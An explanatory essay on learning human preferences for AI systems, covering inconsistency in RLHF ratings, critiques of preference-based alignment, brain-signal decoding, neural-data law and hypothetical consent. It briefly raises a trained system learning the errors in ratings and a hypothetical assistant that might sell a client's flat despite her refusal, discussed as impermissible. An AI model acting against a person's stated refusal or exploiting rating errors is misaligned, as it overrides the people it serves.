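If the raters split 50–50, the gap is ln(50/50), which is 0, so both replies get the same score. The raters may have found the replies equally good and picked one arbitrarily. Or fifty may firmly believe that someone like Ana needs practical help, and the other fifty that she needs to talk first. Or all hundred may have clicked without reading. The fitted scores depend only on the count, so they are the same in every case.

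A developer should respond differently to each case. If the raters are indifferent, either reply will do. If they are firmly divided, the right reply probably depends on the user, and the AI should find out more about her. (How to combine the preferences of people who disagree is a separate problem.) If they didn't read the replies, the developer needs new ratings.

Uneven splits are ambiguous too, for the same reason as the record of Ana's evenings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) works out a case in which raters pick the better answer about 67 per cent of the time. That share would rise if the raters improved or if the answers differed more in quality.

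The developer could ask the same raters again. Those who were firmly divided would mostly repeat their choices, while those who were indifferent or careless would match their first choice only about half the time. To separate these last two groups, the developer could add a pair in which one reply is plainly wrong, which an indifferent rater would notice and a careless one might not. An "equally good" button is less useful than it seems. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a platform where people compare videos, points out that under the Bradley–Terry model a neutral rating has the same effect as no rating.

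### Answers without settled opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have worked hard on how to combine ratings but neglected to check whether there are preferences behind them. They draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology.

Some people answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically. If a pollster asked Ana whether the law should cap estate agents' fees, she would probably tick a box even if she had never thought about it.

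In other cases people care about the subject but have no ranking ready, so they construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. This helps explain why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices, and why people may choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate each separately. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences contain some information. If Ana chose the seaside flat in three-quarters of the versions of the question, she would have a weak preference for it, and a developer could reasonably train on that. If she chose whichever flat was listed first, the developer should not train the model on her choice.

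Raters can also understand the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Two raters could agree about what Ana needs and still choose different replies to her message. A developer who mistakes this for a clash of values might build a personalised model when the question only needs rewriting. Asking the question again will not reveal the problem, because each rater may apply her own reading consistently. Researchers have to interview raters about what they took the words to mean, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

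### How strong is the evidence?

Most of this research concerns surveys and laboratory choices, so Ghafouri and colleagues also examined two datasets of ratings used in AI research. In the first, PRISM, people scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or inattention, and 1 as a genuine view that had not yet settled.

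Ghafouri and colleagues claim that these failures are common for the value judgements that matter most in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or value. PRISM offers little direct support for this. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved value-laden content, and none of those was a non-attitude. Three were constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The result also follows partly from how the researchers classified cases. One main reason they called a case a non-attitude was that they could not think of a preference anyone might plausibly hold about it, which is likely for a greeting but unlikely for a political question. A bored rater could have given the greeting the same scores, although Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too.

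The 44 cases cannot show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper's broader estimates for PRISM also differ widely, with 20 per cent of similar pairs in the main text and about 55 per cent in an appendix that uses a much larger pool.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to moral judgement because people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. The researchers compared ratings for three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 71 per cent of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points, and in 17 per cent they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

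Wording clearly affected some of these judgements, but there were only three pairs, and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent. In one pair, the first request asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the second asks for "detailed steps". A careful rater could consider one more dangerous than the other. A follow-up survey had only fifteen participants.

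The result with the largest practical consequences is that people who were more consistent within a topic, relative to their usual spread of scores, rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. If this pattern holds elsewhere, collecting more ratings will not average out the inconsistency. This does not show that the stricter raters are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out less consistent raters would produce a better reward model. Most raters were still more consistent within a topic than chance would predict, so the ratings do contain information.

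A more direct test for value judgements is to ask people the same moral questions repeatedly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked participants, in ten sessions over two weeks, which patient should receive the only available kidney. It suggests that unstable answers could cause a mismatch between people and AI tools trained on their judgements.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks at several levels of cost. The cheapest is to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least twenty others in between. This identifies people who answer at random, and repeating 5 per cent adds about $250 to a $5,000 job. A more thorough check adds reworded versions of 10 to 15 per cent of items. For datasets that many developers will use, they recommend repeating 20 to 30 per cent of items after a week or two, comparing groups of raters and interviewing some of them, which roughly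 doubles the cost. They would exclude non-attitudes, treat constructed preferences with caution, rewrite questions that people misread, and keep genuine disagreements.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a person with no view and a person whose view depends on the wording need different treatment. They object to adding only a reliability term for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model, because this would place both people on a single scale of noise. A richer model could include separate terms for wording and order, but a developer would still have to collect extra data, varying the wording and order, to estimate them.

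### Should an AI aim at preferences at all?

Suppose Ana's answers pass every check. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating her preferences as the whole of her values would still be a mistake.

One reason is that an AI can know which option a person prefers without knowing why. Ana may rank her daughter's city first because she wants company or feels she ought to be there. If the daughter then takes a job abroad, these reasons support different choices, and the assistant cannot tell from the ranking alone what Ana would want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people build their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty and health. An AI that learns only the resulting rankings is unlikely to extend them to new situations in ways the person would endorse.

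They also object that using a single score assumes all values can be measured against one another. They imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between the two and still not think they are equally good. If she were indifferent, adding $100 to one option should decide the matter, since any bonus breaks a tie between equal scores, but for many people it would not. This may be another reason why raters split evenly. Li reports an experiment in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

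Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. A model of Ana built this way could record that moving is better for seeing her daughter and worse for her friendship with her neighbour, and that she has not decided how to weigh the two. A single score could not show that she is undecided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that an AI should follow standards suited to its role and agreed by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy preferences directly. The standards for an assistant that handles property would presumably forbid it to sell a client's home without her authority, however well it knew her tastes.

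In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent did not say which group's values they meant. The sample leans towards this result because the researchers drew it from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback. The readers agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their score on kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.22 out of 1. They agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, with a kappa of 0.47, so the 82 per cent figure is more reliable than the 79 per cent figure.

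A developer can accept much of this criticism and still collect ratings. A doctor uses a patient's answers as evidence without believing that health consists of them, and a developer can use ratings in the same way. Li describes a tradition in economics that uses the satisfaction of preferences as a proxy for welfare, because people's lives tend to go better when they get what they prefer. Critics reply that people may be misinformed or may have lowered their hopes to fit their circumstances, but an imperfect proxy can still be useful. Burns and colleagues, whom Smart and colleagues quote, assumed in 2023 that developers could align a superhuman research AI well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling what human values are. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning rewards can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values.

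This defence is convincing when raters choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. It is weaker when developers train a system hard towards high scores on contested questions, because the system can also learn the errors in the ratings.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing bare rankings with "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to a person and distinguish lasting values from impulses, addictions and outside pressure. It points out that someone who puts her career before her relationships produces the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. An assistant with a thicker model might learn that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy, not just about living as long as possible. The paper calls the approach "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. Someone must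 also decide what counts as a value and what counts as pressure, which is another normative assumption. Ana might regard her sense of duty towards her daughter as one of her deepest values and resent an assistant that classified it as social pressure.

### What does a rating permit?

The rater who preferred reply A answered a question about two pieces of text. By taking the job, she presumably agreed that the company could use her answer in training. She did not authorise what the trained AI later does for Ana, and she could not have, because the duty not to sell Ana's flat is owed to Ana. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human feedback in 2022, they acknowledged that they had aligned it with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" (quoted by Smart and colleagues). Smart and colleagues also found that some developers now use AI models as raters, and in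 those cases no person has even expressed a preference.

The same gap remains if Ana does the rating herself. Suppose her assistant shows her two draft letters to an estate agent and she picks the warmer one. She has said which she prefers, but she may not want to send either until the spring. Or suppose it shows her an offer of £310,000 that requires her to leave in three weeks and another of £300,000 that gives her six months. She can prefer the second and still find both unacceptable.

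The Bradley–Terry scores have no threshold above which an act becomes permissible, because adding 50 to all of them does not change the preferences they predict. Including "don't sell" among the options would not create such a threshold, because Ana could rank a sale above it without authorising anyone to sell.

Ana can give permission by tapping a button if the button makes clear that tapping it gives permission. If it is labelled "Send this letter", her tap both chooses the letter and authorises the assistant to send it. Whether a tap counts as permission depends on what the assistant asked her and what she could reasonably take her answer to do.

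Permission does not depend on having a settled preference either. Ana may have no view about which of two estate agents should value the flat, and say "use the first one" just to be done with the question. A week later she might have said the second, so her answer would fail a test of consistency, and it reveals almost nothing about what she wants. The assistant may still ring the first agent. If the assistant had worded the question to steer her towards that agent, her consent would be open to challenge on other grounds.

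When Ana gives the assistant a direct instruction such as "Sell the flat", she normally tells it what she wants and, if her consent is valid, authorises it to act. Other statements do only one of these things. If she says "I'd love to live near my daughter", she expresses a want but gives no permission. She permits something she does not want when she says "You can put it on the market if you think that's best, though I'd rather stay".

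An assistant can use inference to work out what an instruction means. "Sort out the flat" could mean cleaning it or selling it, and the assistant can use what it knows about Ana to judge which she meant. That judgement is an estimate of what she meant to authorise, and if she might have meant selling the flat, the assistant should check with her.

An assistant could lose this distinction if it treated everything Ana said as evidence about her reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the noisy-choice model to ratings and ordinary language. Suppose the assistant starts with its estimate of 95 per cent that Ana wants to sell, and she says "Don't sell". Suppose also that 5 per cent of people who want to sell would say this in her position, perhaps because they want to wait, compared with 60 per cent of people who don't want to sell. The odds that she wants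 to sell fall from 19 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 61 per cent. The assistant would still think she probably wants to sell, and it might be right, but it must not sell her flat because she has refused permission.

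## Could wants be read directly from the brain?

An observer who has only Ana's train tickets and her words must guess what produced them. Recording her brain might seem to remove the guesswork. Researchers can already use brain activity to tell, with better-than-chance accuracy, which option a person chose, whether they like a picture and which words they are silently imagining.

Researchers do this by decoding, which means training a model to map recorded brain activity to a choice, a word or some other label. They record someone's brain over many trials and label each trial with what the person chose or what the screen told them to imagine. The model learns which patterns of activity go with which labels, and the researchers test it on trials not used in training. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. A decoder with 80 per cent accuracy does much better than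 that but is still wrong in one trial out of five.

How much a researcher can read from the brain depends heavily on the recording method. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks activity millisecond by millisecond but blurs together signals from large areas. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. It locates activity to within a few millimetres, but its signal lags behind the activity by seconds, and the person has to lie in a scanner. Implanted electrodes can record individual neurons but require brain surgery.

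### What decoders can detect

In *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, researchers recorded neurons while people chose between rewards that came at different times. They decoded the choices with 78 per cent accuracy from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, and with about 73 per cent accuracy from the amygdala and the hippocampus. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers built each decoder only from neurons that already responded to the choice. They also pooled neurons from different participants, so they did not decode any one person's choices at these rates.

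EEG needs no surgery, and several groups have used it to give feedback to machines. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded EEG from ten healthy volunteers as each judged 130 computer-generated images. The best decoder distinguished "satisfied" from "unsatisfied" with 80.68 per cent accuracy, using activity from before the volunteers pressed a button. Removing the electrodes over the brain's movement area made the least difference to its accuracy, which suggests that it was not just detecting preparation to move a finger.

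Zhang and colleagues then put the decoder in a loop. If it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the system drew a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65 per cent on the first attempt to 92 per cent after the loop, though extra attempts might have helped without any EEG. Zhang and colleagues argue that quality rose steadily from round to round, which random restarts would not produce. But the brain signal only determined whether to try again, and the language model used the picture to work out what to change.

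An accuracy of 80 per cent would also be less useful to Ana than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of satisfying and unsatisfying trials, whereas most people dislike most of the flats they look at. Suppose Ana views 100 listings and likes 10. A decoder that classified 80 per cent of each group correctly would flag 8 of the 10 she likes and 18 of the 90 she does not. She would like fewer than a third of the 26 listings it flagged.

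Other researchers use error-related potentials, brief EEG responses that occur when someone notices a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used them to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability p that a person had perceived an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p in addition to rewards for the task. Late in training, it succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. An arm rewarded only for finishing and penalised for collisions never succeeded, and one with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54 per cent.

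The decoders were mostly 70 to 90 per cent accurate, so fairly noisy signals can evidently train a machine. It is unclear whether the arm learned what anyone wanted, because Kim replayed recordings of twelve people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, not the simulated arm. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) also uses a limited set of existing recordings. Instead of EEG, it uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull.

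The results that come closest to mind-reading use implants. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had lost intelligible speech to a stroke or to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Existing implants let such patients communicate by trying to speak, which is tiring. Kunz and colleagues asked them to imagine speaking instead. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the system decoding their imagined speech got 14 to 33 per cent of words wrong for the three people who tried it. With 125,000 words, it got 26 to 54 per cent wrong for two of them.

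In those tests a screen told the participants what to imagine, but Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. One woman memorised a sequence of three arrows before moving a joystick, and a decoder could pick out the directions from a speech area of her brain, presumably because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. It could not do so when she memorised the same kind of movement as a drawing. When two other participants counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise. Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants were asked to think of a favourite film quotation, for instance, the decoder produced mostly gibberish.

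Since an implant could pick up thoughts that its owner wanted to keep private, the researchers tested two safeguards. The first trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat imagined sentences as silence, which worked on recorded data. The second made the system ignore inner speech until it detected an imagined keyword. In real-time tests with one participant, it detected the keyword with 98.75 per cent accuracy.

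### Why a signal is not yet a preference

A decoder gets its labels from what people do or say. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, researchers first asked people to bid money for goods, then scanned fourteen of them as they chose between those goods and a fixed sum. The researchers used the bids to measure how much each item was worth to each person, and looked for brain activity that matched those values. This method can find where the brain represents the value implied by a person's bids, but it can't reveal whether those bids were too high.

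Similarly, if a decoder trained on Ana's past answers indicated that she wanted to sell while she said that she wanted to stay, its designers would normally count this as the decoder's mistake. They could instead treat the decoder's output as what she really wanted, but that would be a normative assumption that they could not derive from the recording.

Decoders also work best when people's preferences are clear. Zhang and colleagues asked for every rating twice and discarded the trials on which the two ratings disagreed, because ambivalence does not produce the clear signals that decoding needs. This makes sense for training a decoder, but it means that the 80.68 per cent figure does not measure how well the method works for someone who is ambivalent, as Ana may be about her home.

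A brain signal may also measure something other than what a person wants. An error-related potential, for example, occurs when something clashes with what the person expected. If the assistant showed Ana a houseboat, her brain might register surprise that has little to do with whether she would enjoy living on one.

Neuroscientists draw a further distinction between wanting and liking. In experiments published in 1998, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many people associate with pleasure. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if left to themselves. Yet when the researchers put sugar water in the rats' mouths, their faces showed the same signs of enjoyment as other rats' faces. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives the pursuit of a reward and that other systems produce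 the pleasure of getting it. They use this distinction to partly explain addiction, in which a person can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

Both of these differ from what a person thinks best on reflection. Ana might feel a strong pull to open the property app at three in the morning, get no pleasure from it, and believe at breakfast that she ought to stay where she is. Three decoders, one for each of these signals, could all be perfectly accurate and still lead to different conclusions about whether she wants to move. Someone would still have to decide which signal gives Ana's ranking of the options.

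### Would a perfect simulation settle it?

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward function can be made to fit any behaviour. Armstrong argues that even if the assistant could simulate Ana's whole brain without error, it still could not determine her values from the simulation.

Armstrong distinguishes three things that an observer might know. The first is what Ana would do in every situation. The second is the algorithm that makes her do it, including all its parts and how they affect each other. The third is which parts hold her beliefs, which hold her preferences and which pick her actions. A simulation provides the first two but not the third, and Armstrong argues that more than one way of assigning these roles to the parts will fit.

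A brain circuit might become active when Ana thinks of her daughter's street and make her more likely to buy a ticket. One scientist could call it a desire to be near her daughter. Another could call it a belief that her daughter needs help, which acts together with a general desire to be useful. A third could call it a habit left over from the year her grandchild was born. They could agree about what every neuron does and still disagree about whether Ana would want to move if her daughter turned out to be managing well.

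Armstrong argues that even if Ana knows what she wants, and a perfect copy of her brain must therefore contain that information, somebody would first have to specify which part of the copy amounts to her knowing it. This is the labelling problem again. Asking the simulated Ana would not solve it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even changing the order of questions can change how people judge their own values, so someone must choose which of her possible answers to believe.

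Another critic compares values to the files on a computer. Nobody has trouble finding files, though by Armstrong's reasoning one might conclude that computers have none, since a physicist could describe every transistor without mentioning a file. People can find them because they agree that a file is roughly whatever appears in the file viewer. The critic thinks a similarly rough rule would work for values, such as assuming that what people do serves their values better than most of the other things they could have done.

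This seems a good reply to anyone who concludes that Ana has no values or that nobody could ever find them. It doesn't refute Armstrong, because the critic's rule is itself a normative assumption. How much has to be assumed is still in dispute, and looking inside the brain does help with that question.

Ana's behaviour can't rule out that she wants nothing and that her planner is simply a list of everything she does, but brain recordings could. If they showed her brain representing two flats, comparing them and changing the comparison when the rent on one went up, a bare list would be a false description of how she works. Armstrong agrees that access to the brain makes the task easier, because someone who can identify one area as involved in pleasure and another in memory needs fewer assumptions about the rest. He also suggests general constraints, such as that preferences should change more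 slowly than beliefs when new information arrives. By that standard, a circuit that changes every time Ana reads a train timetable probably holds beliefs.

Brain mechanisms are less help in ruling out the suggestion that Ana dreads her daughter and always picks the worst means of avoiding her. Scientists could rename every signal they call "valuable" as "dreadful", and rename the process that seeks it out to match, without any change in how the neurons fire. To exclude this reading, they have to tie the signal to something outside the circuit, such as smiling, relief or asking for more, and assume that these express liking. Hardly anyone would reject that assumption, but the assumptions needed to decide between Ana at three in the morning and Ana at breakfast are much more open to dispute.

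### Patients who answer from a scanner

Some people have used their brain activity to tell others something on purpose. Patients in a vegetative state are awake at times but show no behavioural sign of awareness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through her home. On fMRI scans, each task activated different areas of her brain, the same areas it activated in healthy volunteers.

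Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues turned this into a way of answering questions in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010). They tested 54 patients who were in a vegetative state or showed only minimal signs of consciousness. Five could change their brain activity on request. Further bedside examination found some sign of awareness in three of them and none in the other two. One patient then answered yes-or-no questions about his life, such as his father's name, by using one kind of imagery for yes and the other for no. His brain activity matched the right answer to five of six questions, and the relevant areas showed almost no activity for the sixth. Nobody managed to communicate with him outside the scanner.

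If he had been guessing, he would have got all five answers right about 3 per cent of the time. An unaware patient would be unlikely to produce the patterns at all, so there is good reason to think he understood the questions. The result is weaker evidence about the 49 patients who showed no response. Some may have been asleep or unable to hear, and others may have been aware but unable to keep up the imagery.

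Sceptics point out that a patient like this may know his father's name and still lack the capacity to consent to surgery. A correct answer in the scanner shows that he can communicate and remember some things, which covers only part of the British test of capacity. It doesn't show that he can weigh a risk of infection against a chance of recovery, and the injury that took away his movement may also have damaged his judgement. He can't ask a question of his own or say "it depends". If no signal appears, his doctors can't tell whether he is refusing, undecided or asleep.

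Those who want to let such patients decide reply that capacity depends on the decision. Monti and colleagues suggested asking patients whether they are in pain, which could guide the use of painkillers. A yes to that question is a report and not yet consent, but a patient who can give it might also be able to accept or decline a painkiller. Doctors could test his understanding with a series of simple questions: would this drug make you sleepy, is it meant to cure you, can you stop taking it? They could reword the questions and repeat them on another day. And if a patient can understand and answer, leaving the decision to others without asking him ignores someone who is able to take part. (Deciding for a patient who can't answer at all is a different problem.)

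Repeating a question would reduce decoding errors. Suppose the scanner reads each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and doctors require three yeses in a row. A patient who means no would appear to say yes three times in only 0.8 per cent of cases. A patient who means yes would pass about half the time, and doctors would have to ask the others again. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they would not be if the patient had misunderstood the question. Repetition also cannot show that the patient has weighed the decision. Relying on scanner answers therefore seems reasonable for minor decisions that doctors can reverse. But before withdrawing life support, doctors would require much more than repeated yeses from a patient who could speak.

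### When would a decoded yes be consent?

The patient in the scanner meets the main demand of each account of consent. If consent is a state of mind, his imagery is evidence of it. He also meets the demand for communication, because he imagined tennis in order to tell somebody yes. He did not need to move his muscles, because outward behaviour is required so that the other party can tell what a person has permitted, and a scanner that works well enough makes that possible.

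The accounts can have different implications for consent when a device picks up something its owner did not mean to convey. Suppose Ana has an implant that decodes inner speech, and while she is washing up it produces the words "oh, just sell it". On the communicative view, she has permitted nothing, since she wasn't talking to anyone. On the mental-state view, she might have consented, if she had really chosen at that moment to let the assistant sell. But the words alone are weak evidence of that choice, because people often think sentences they don't endorse. She may have been quoting her brother, rehearsing an argument or complaining about the stairs.

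Error signals are even further from consent. Kim considers it an advantage that error-related potentials are automatic and involuntary, because a robot can learn from them without interrupting anyone. But because they are involuntary, they can't count as permission on either view. Even on the mental-state view, a person consents by an act of will, and Ana can't choose whether her brain finds something surprising. If the assistant drew up a contract and detected no error signal when she glanced at it, she still wouldn't have chosen to agree to it.

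The password that Kunz and colleagues tested could show intention as well as protect privacy. By imagining it, Ana would show that she meant the device to pick up what came next. On the communicative view, her thought over the washing-up lacked that intention. But the password would not show what she was permitting. She might unlock the device to write to her daughter, "If the stairs get worse I'll tell it to sell." The assistant would still have to ask whether she authorises it to sell, and treat only her reply to that question as an answer. It should also show her the decoded reply and have her confirm it, because at least a quarter of words were wrong with the large vocabulary, and missing one "don't" would be enough for it to sell her home against her will.

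Kunz and colleagues also found that brain activity differs depending on whether a person is trying to say a word or only imagining saying it, even in a man who could move only his eyes. Of the signals in these experiments, this difference comes closest to a neural mark of intending to speak. But it shows only that a person is trying to say the word, not that they mean it, since an actor who says "I do" on stage is also trying to say it.

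A pluralist such as Keiser could give passive decoding a small role. If a reliable device showed that Ana was content for the assistant to reorder her coffee, the assistant would run little risk of wronging her by doing so. Keiser's requirement to find out more before risking a serious wrong would still apply to the flat, and a device that could detect Ana's willingness could presumably also let her answer a question.

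### The law on mental privacy

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on who may collect and keep brain data. Chile acted first, with a 2021 constitutional amendment that obliges its lawmakers to safeguard brain activity and "the information derived from it". Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, then brought a case against Emotiv, an American company whose Insight headset had recorded his EEG. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, Chile's Supreme Court ruled in August 2023 that storing his data violated his mental integrity and privacy, and ordered the company to delete it.

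The dispute was partly about the scope of consent. According to BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023), Emotiv told the court that its users sign consent forms and that it anonymises their data before any research. Girardi said he had never given the company permission to use his data in that way. Lawyers have since disagreed about how much the new constitutional right contributed to the result, because ordinary privacy law might have been enough. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) discusses whether brain data count as personal data and whether they belong in a special category.

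The ruling clearly covered stored recordings, but it was less clear about conclusions that software draws from them. If a headset helped the assistant reach its figure of 95 per cent, that figure might well be "information derived from" Ana's brain activity, but Chile has not settled who would supervise its use. The public health authority decided in 2024 that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment. A bill to spell out the constitutional protection has passed the Senate, and a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing evidence on it in April 2026. *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* describes the bill as stalled and the amendment as working more as guidance than regulation.

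Pluribus News counts five U.S. states with laws on neural data: Colorado and California since 2024, Connecticut and Montana since 2025, and Vermont since 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature at the time of that count. Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) reports that Colorado and Montana require companies to get express consent before collecting or using neural data, and to get further consent or offer a chance to opt out before disclosing it. Connecticut generally forbids companies to process neural data unless the processing is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly agrees, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026).

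UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that it is not legally binding. UNESCO's announcement, reprinted in IT Edge News' *Ethics of neurotechnology*, says the Recommendation insists on explicit consent and full transparency, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-therapeutic use on children.

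The American laws also depend heavily on how a company obtained its information. Connecticut's, which took effect in July 2026, covers information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system" (quoted in Collins, 2026, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*). Montana's includes the peripheral nerves but excludes non-neural information that a company derives from the physical effects of neural activity. Under either definition, an EEG recording of Ana looking at flats is neural data, and her searches and messages are not, even if the assistant draws the same conclusion from both. Ana's assistant reached its estimate without a headset, so a law confined to neural data would not protect her. Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* discusses whether mental privacy is really separate from other kinds of privacy.

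## Is a correct prediction that someone would agree as good as their agreement?

Suppose Ana's assistant can predict with 99% accuracy how she would reply if it asked, "May I sell the flat for you?" This time it predicts a yes. Asking her seems like a formality, since she would almost certainly agree. Philosophers use the term "hypothetical consent" for agreement that someone would have given if asked. It is easy to confuse with tacit and presumed consent, which also involve no spoken yes.

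### Consent without a spoken yes

Tacit consent is real consent that a person gives by staying silent or by acting in a way that counts as agreement. At a residents' meeting in Ana's building, the chair proposes painting the stairwell green, asks for objections and waits. Ana dislikes green but says nothing. She has consented, as long as she heard the question, knew what her silence would mean and could have objected without much trouble.

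Presumed consent applies to people who have not made their decision known. Since 2020, English law has treated most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have recorded a refusal, although doctors still consult the family. Supporters of opt-out systems argue that most people are willing to donate but never get round to registering. Someone who knows the rule, thinks it over and decides not to opt out may have consented tacitly, but the law also presumes the agreement of people who have never heard of the rule and have done nothing to consent. That may be good policy, but the presumption is false for any of them who object to donation.

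Hypothetical consent is a claim about what a particular person would decide under stated conditions. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives the example of an unconscious woman who will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's permission to give one. She can't consent, but she would if she were awake.

Ana's assistant could appeal to any of these kinds of consent. If it writes "I'll accept this offer on Friday unless you object", and Ana reads the message and lets Friday pass, she may have consented tacitly. If the message went to a folder she never opens, her silence is not tacit consent. If the provider's terms say that users approve any sale above the market price unless they opt out, the provider is presuming her consent. The 99 per cent prediction concerns only hypothetical consent.

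### Does hypothetical consent do any work?

One objection is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. As Enoch puts it, water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't relieve a person's thirst, and a runner doesn't earn a medal just because she would have won.

Another objection starts by asking why the patient would have agreed. Presumably she wants to live, and there are people and projects she cares about. But these already seem to be good reasons for giving her blood. Enoch sets the objection out in steps and calls it the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it runs:

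1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of her underlying reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch is willing to grant the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, and several structures might make it soluble. If a biologist wants to explain an effect that any soluble substance would have, solubility is a better explanation than the particular structure, because the structure makes no difference. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she fears death, because she always obeys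 doctors or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in all of these cases, and may not if she would have refused, then the doctor needs to know only that she would have agreed.

This reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To argue that it does, Enoch compares two more unconscious patients who need blood. One is a Christian Scientist who, in Enoch's example, rejects transfusions on religious grounds. The other is terrified of needles. Both would refuse if awake, and it would be good for both to survive. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man who fears needles, and that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling.

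Both patients would refuse, so their predicted answers can't explain the difference. Asking what they would choose if they were rational doesn't help either, since the man might then lose his fear and the woman her faith. Enoch's explanation is that her refusal reflects a deeper commitment than his. He borrows an idea from Harry Frankfurt and considers which desires people want to have. The man would gladly be rid of his fear and regards it as something that happens to him. The woman wants to keep the desires that her faith gives her and to act on them, so overriding her refusal attacks something central to who she is.

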